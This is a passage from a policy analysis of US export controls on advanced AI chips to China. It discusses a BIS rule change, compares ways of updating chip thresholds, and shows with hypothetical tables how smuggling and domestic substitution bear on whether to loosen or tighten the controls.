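The rule also narrows the ways a chip factory can prove that a customer's advanced chip is not restricted. Morrison Foerster says designers that are neither approved nor authorised can no longer use some routes that the January 2025 due diligence rule allowed, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. BIS says the change affects designers in places where AI chips need a licence. Those places presumably include the five new countries, which would make it harder for Huawei to order through a design firm in Singapore.

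The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restores some older licence requirements that the Diffusion Rule had displaced. A 30-day grace period covers certain shipments already on their way. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change the details.

### Comparing ways to update a rule

A government can leave a threshold in place until someone decides to change it, or it can write the conditions for change into the rule. Either way, it has to account for buyers who stockpile before a change, companies that manipulate whatever the rule measures, and an industry that plans factories and products years ahead.

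| Design | Stockpiling | Gaming | Stability for industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Low until buyers expect a change | High, because designers can aim just below it | High until a sudden revision |
| Threshold tied to China's best chip | Low if it can only rise | Moderate, because the result depends on what counts as available | Moderate |
| Volume cap | Buyers may rush to fill it | Moderate, through front companies and miscounting | High if the formula is simple |
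| Expiry date | High if a permission expires, low if a ban does | Low for the date, but both sides will lobby over renewal | Clear date, uncertain outcome |
| Scheduled review | High before a review likely to tighten the rule | Moderate, through selective evidence | Moderate |
| Automatic trigger | High as a tightening trigger approaches | High | Good if everyone can see the indicator |

Stockpiling mostly matters when a rule is about to become stricter. In December 2024, between the announcement of the HBM control and its compliance deadline, Samsung reportedly shipped China enough HBM for about 700,000 Ascend 910Cs. China's 2020 antitrust conditions also give Chinese buyers a legal basis for stockpiling. According to the Congressional Research Service, the conditions require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of GPUs.

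Buyers who expect a rule to loosen have the opposite incentive, since they can wait for a better chip. A government can therefore safely give notice of loosening but should tighten without warning. The computer controls partly followed this approach. When the president raised the threshold above which exporters had to notify the government of a sale, the change took effect only six months after a report to Congress.

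The limit could be indexed to China's best chip, so that it rises as that chip improves. A supplement to the 1991 National Academies report called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and preferred an index, though the supplement did not represent the main panel's views. An index would stop the United States from withholding chips that China can make itself. But if a single laboratory chip could raise the limit, the index would not account for the shortage that makes the controls work. It would therefore need a minimum production quantity, such as 500,000 chips a year made with Chinese processors and memory.

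In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, only the Ascend 950PR would probably meet that condition. It has a TPP of about 8,000, so the index would raise the main threshold from 4,800 to around 8,000. But the 950PR has slow memory. An American chip with the same TPP and good HBM would be much better at generating text, and selling it would repeat the mistake made with the H20. The index would have to cover memory speed too.

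Volume caps suit AI better than chip thresholds do because they limit total compute. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set a cap for each company in most countries, and the January 2026 policy on the H200 has one tied to American sales. A cap should count H100e, since a cap on the number of chips would encourage buyers to choose the most powerful ones. It also depends on knowing who the buyers are, because a buyer with ten front companies can collect ten allowances.

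**Expiry dates and reviews.** An expiry date forces a decision, but its risks depend on whether it ends a ban or a suspension. The suspension of the rule on affiliates, for example, gives unlisted subsidiaries a reason to buy chipmaking equipment before the suspension ends on 10 January 2027. If a ban has an expiry date, an agency that misses the deadline could accidentally open the market.

Scheduled reviews avoid that danger, though officials may not hold them on time. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government used to put off reviews until industry pressure built up. Reviews can also be one-sided. A letter from a computer industry coalition prompted the 2002 increase, and industry supplied the main evidence for it. An annual review of the chip rules would need its own data on Chinese production and smuggling, and an outside auditor to check that the agency had done the analysis.

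Automatic triggers would have helped with the H20, since BIS could easily have seen the sales. They are much riskier when an interested party controls the indicator. If the United States promised to loosen its rules once Huawei made a million good chips, Nvidia would have a reason to exaggerate Huawei's output and Huawei might have a reason to hide it. A rule that tightened when CXMT's yield passed 50 percent would encourage CXMT to underreport its yield.

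A trigger that starts a decision would be safer than one that changes the rule automatically. BIS could draft the change in advance and be required, within 60 days of the trigger, to adopt it or explain to Congress why not. It could publish the triggers for loosening but share those for tightening only with Congress and allies, so that buyers couldn't anticipate a restriction. Combined with a fixed threshold and an annual review, this would give companies reasonable stability between changes, though it wouldn't make an unwilling president act.

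### Why substitution can justify loosening or tightening

Evidence that China is replacing restricted chips doesn't by itself show whether to loosen or tighten a rule. For example, in 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox found that Chinese users were clustering computers. It recommended testing computers for clustering before export, and lowering the limits if China refused inspections. In 2002, the State Department argued that governments could no longer effectively control powerful computers because countries could link weaker ones, which supported raising the threshold.

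They also disagreed with others about how well clusters worked as substitutes. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not match a single powerful computer. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate.

For AI chips, the source of the replacements matters as much as their number. Suppose a rule withholds 1,000,000 H100e from China and China regains 600,000, a replacement ratio of 0.6. The hypothetical cases below show what happens if better enforcement stops half the smuggling and nothing replaces the lost chips.

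| Source of the 600,000 | New ratio | China's shortfall (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 smuggled, 100,000 domestic | 0.35 | Rises from 400,000 to 650,000 |
| 100,000 smuggled, 500,000 domestic | 0.55 | Rises from 400,000 to 450,000 |

Enforcement achieves five times as much in the first case, although both cases start with the same ratio. Dropping the rule would give China about 400,000 H100e in either case. Loosening the rule is therefore harmful while the ratio is well below 1, even if China has found many replacements. It is much less harmful when the ratio is near 1 and the replacements come from sources the United States can't restrict, because the rule would then mainly take sales from American companies.

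Chinese chip production isn't always a reason to loosen export controls. If Chinese factories depend on imported tools, parts or memory, the United States and its allies may be able to restrict those instead. Whether they should depends on how much compute this would deny China, how much it would cost American and allied companies, and whether it would push China to replace those imports too.

On current estimates, smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei chips with foreign parts still supply much of China's compute. If the goal is to limit China's total AI compute, this favours closing those routes over selling China more chips. The case for loosening the controls would become much stronger if Chinese factories could make good chips and memory in large numbers without foreign help. It is already stronger if the only concern is direct military use, since Beijing can probably give its armed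 forces enough chips whatever the rule is.
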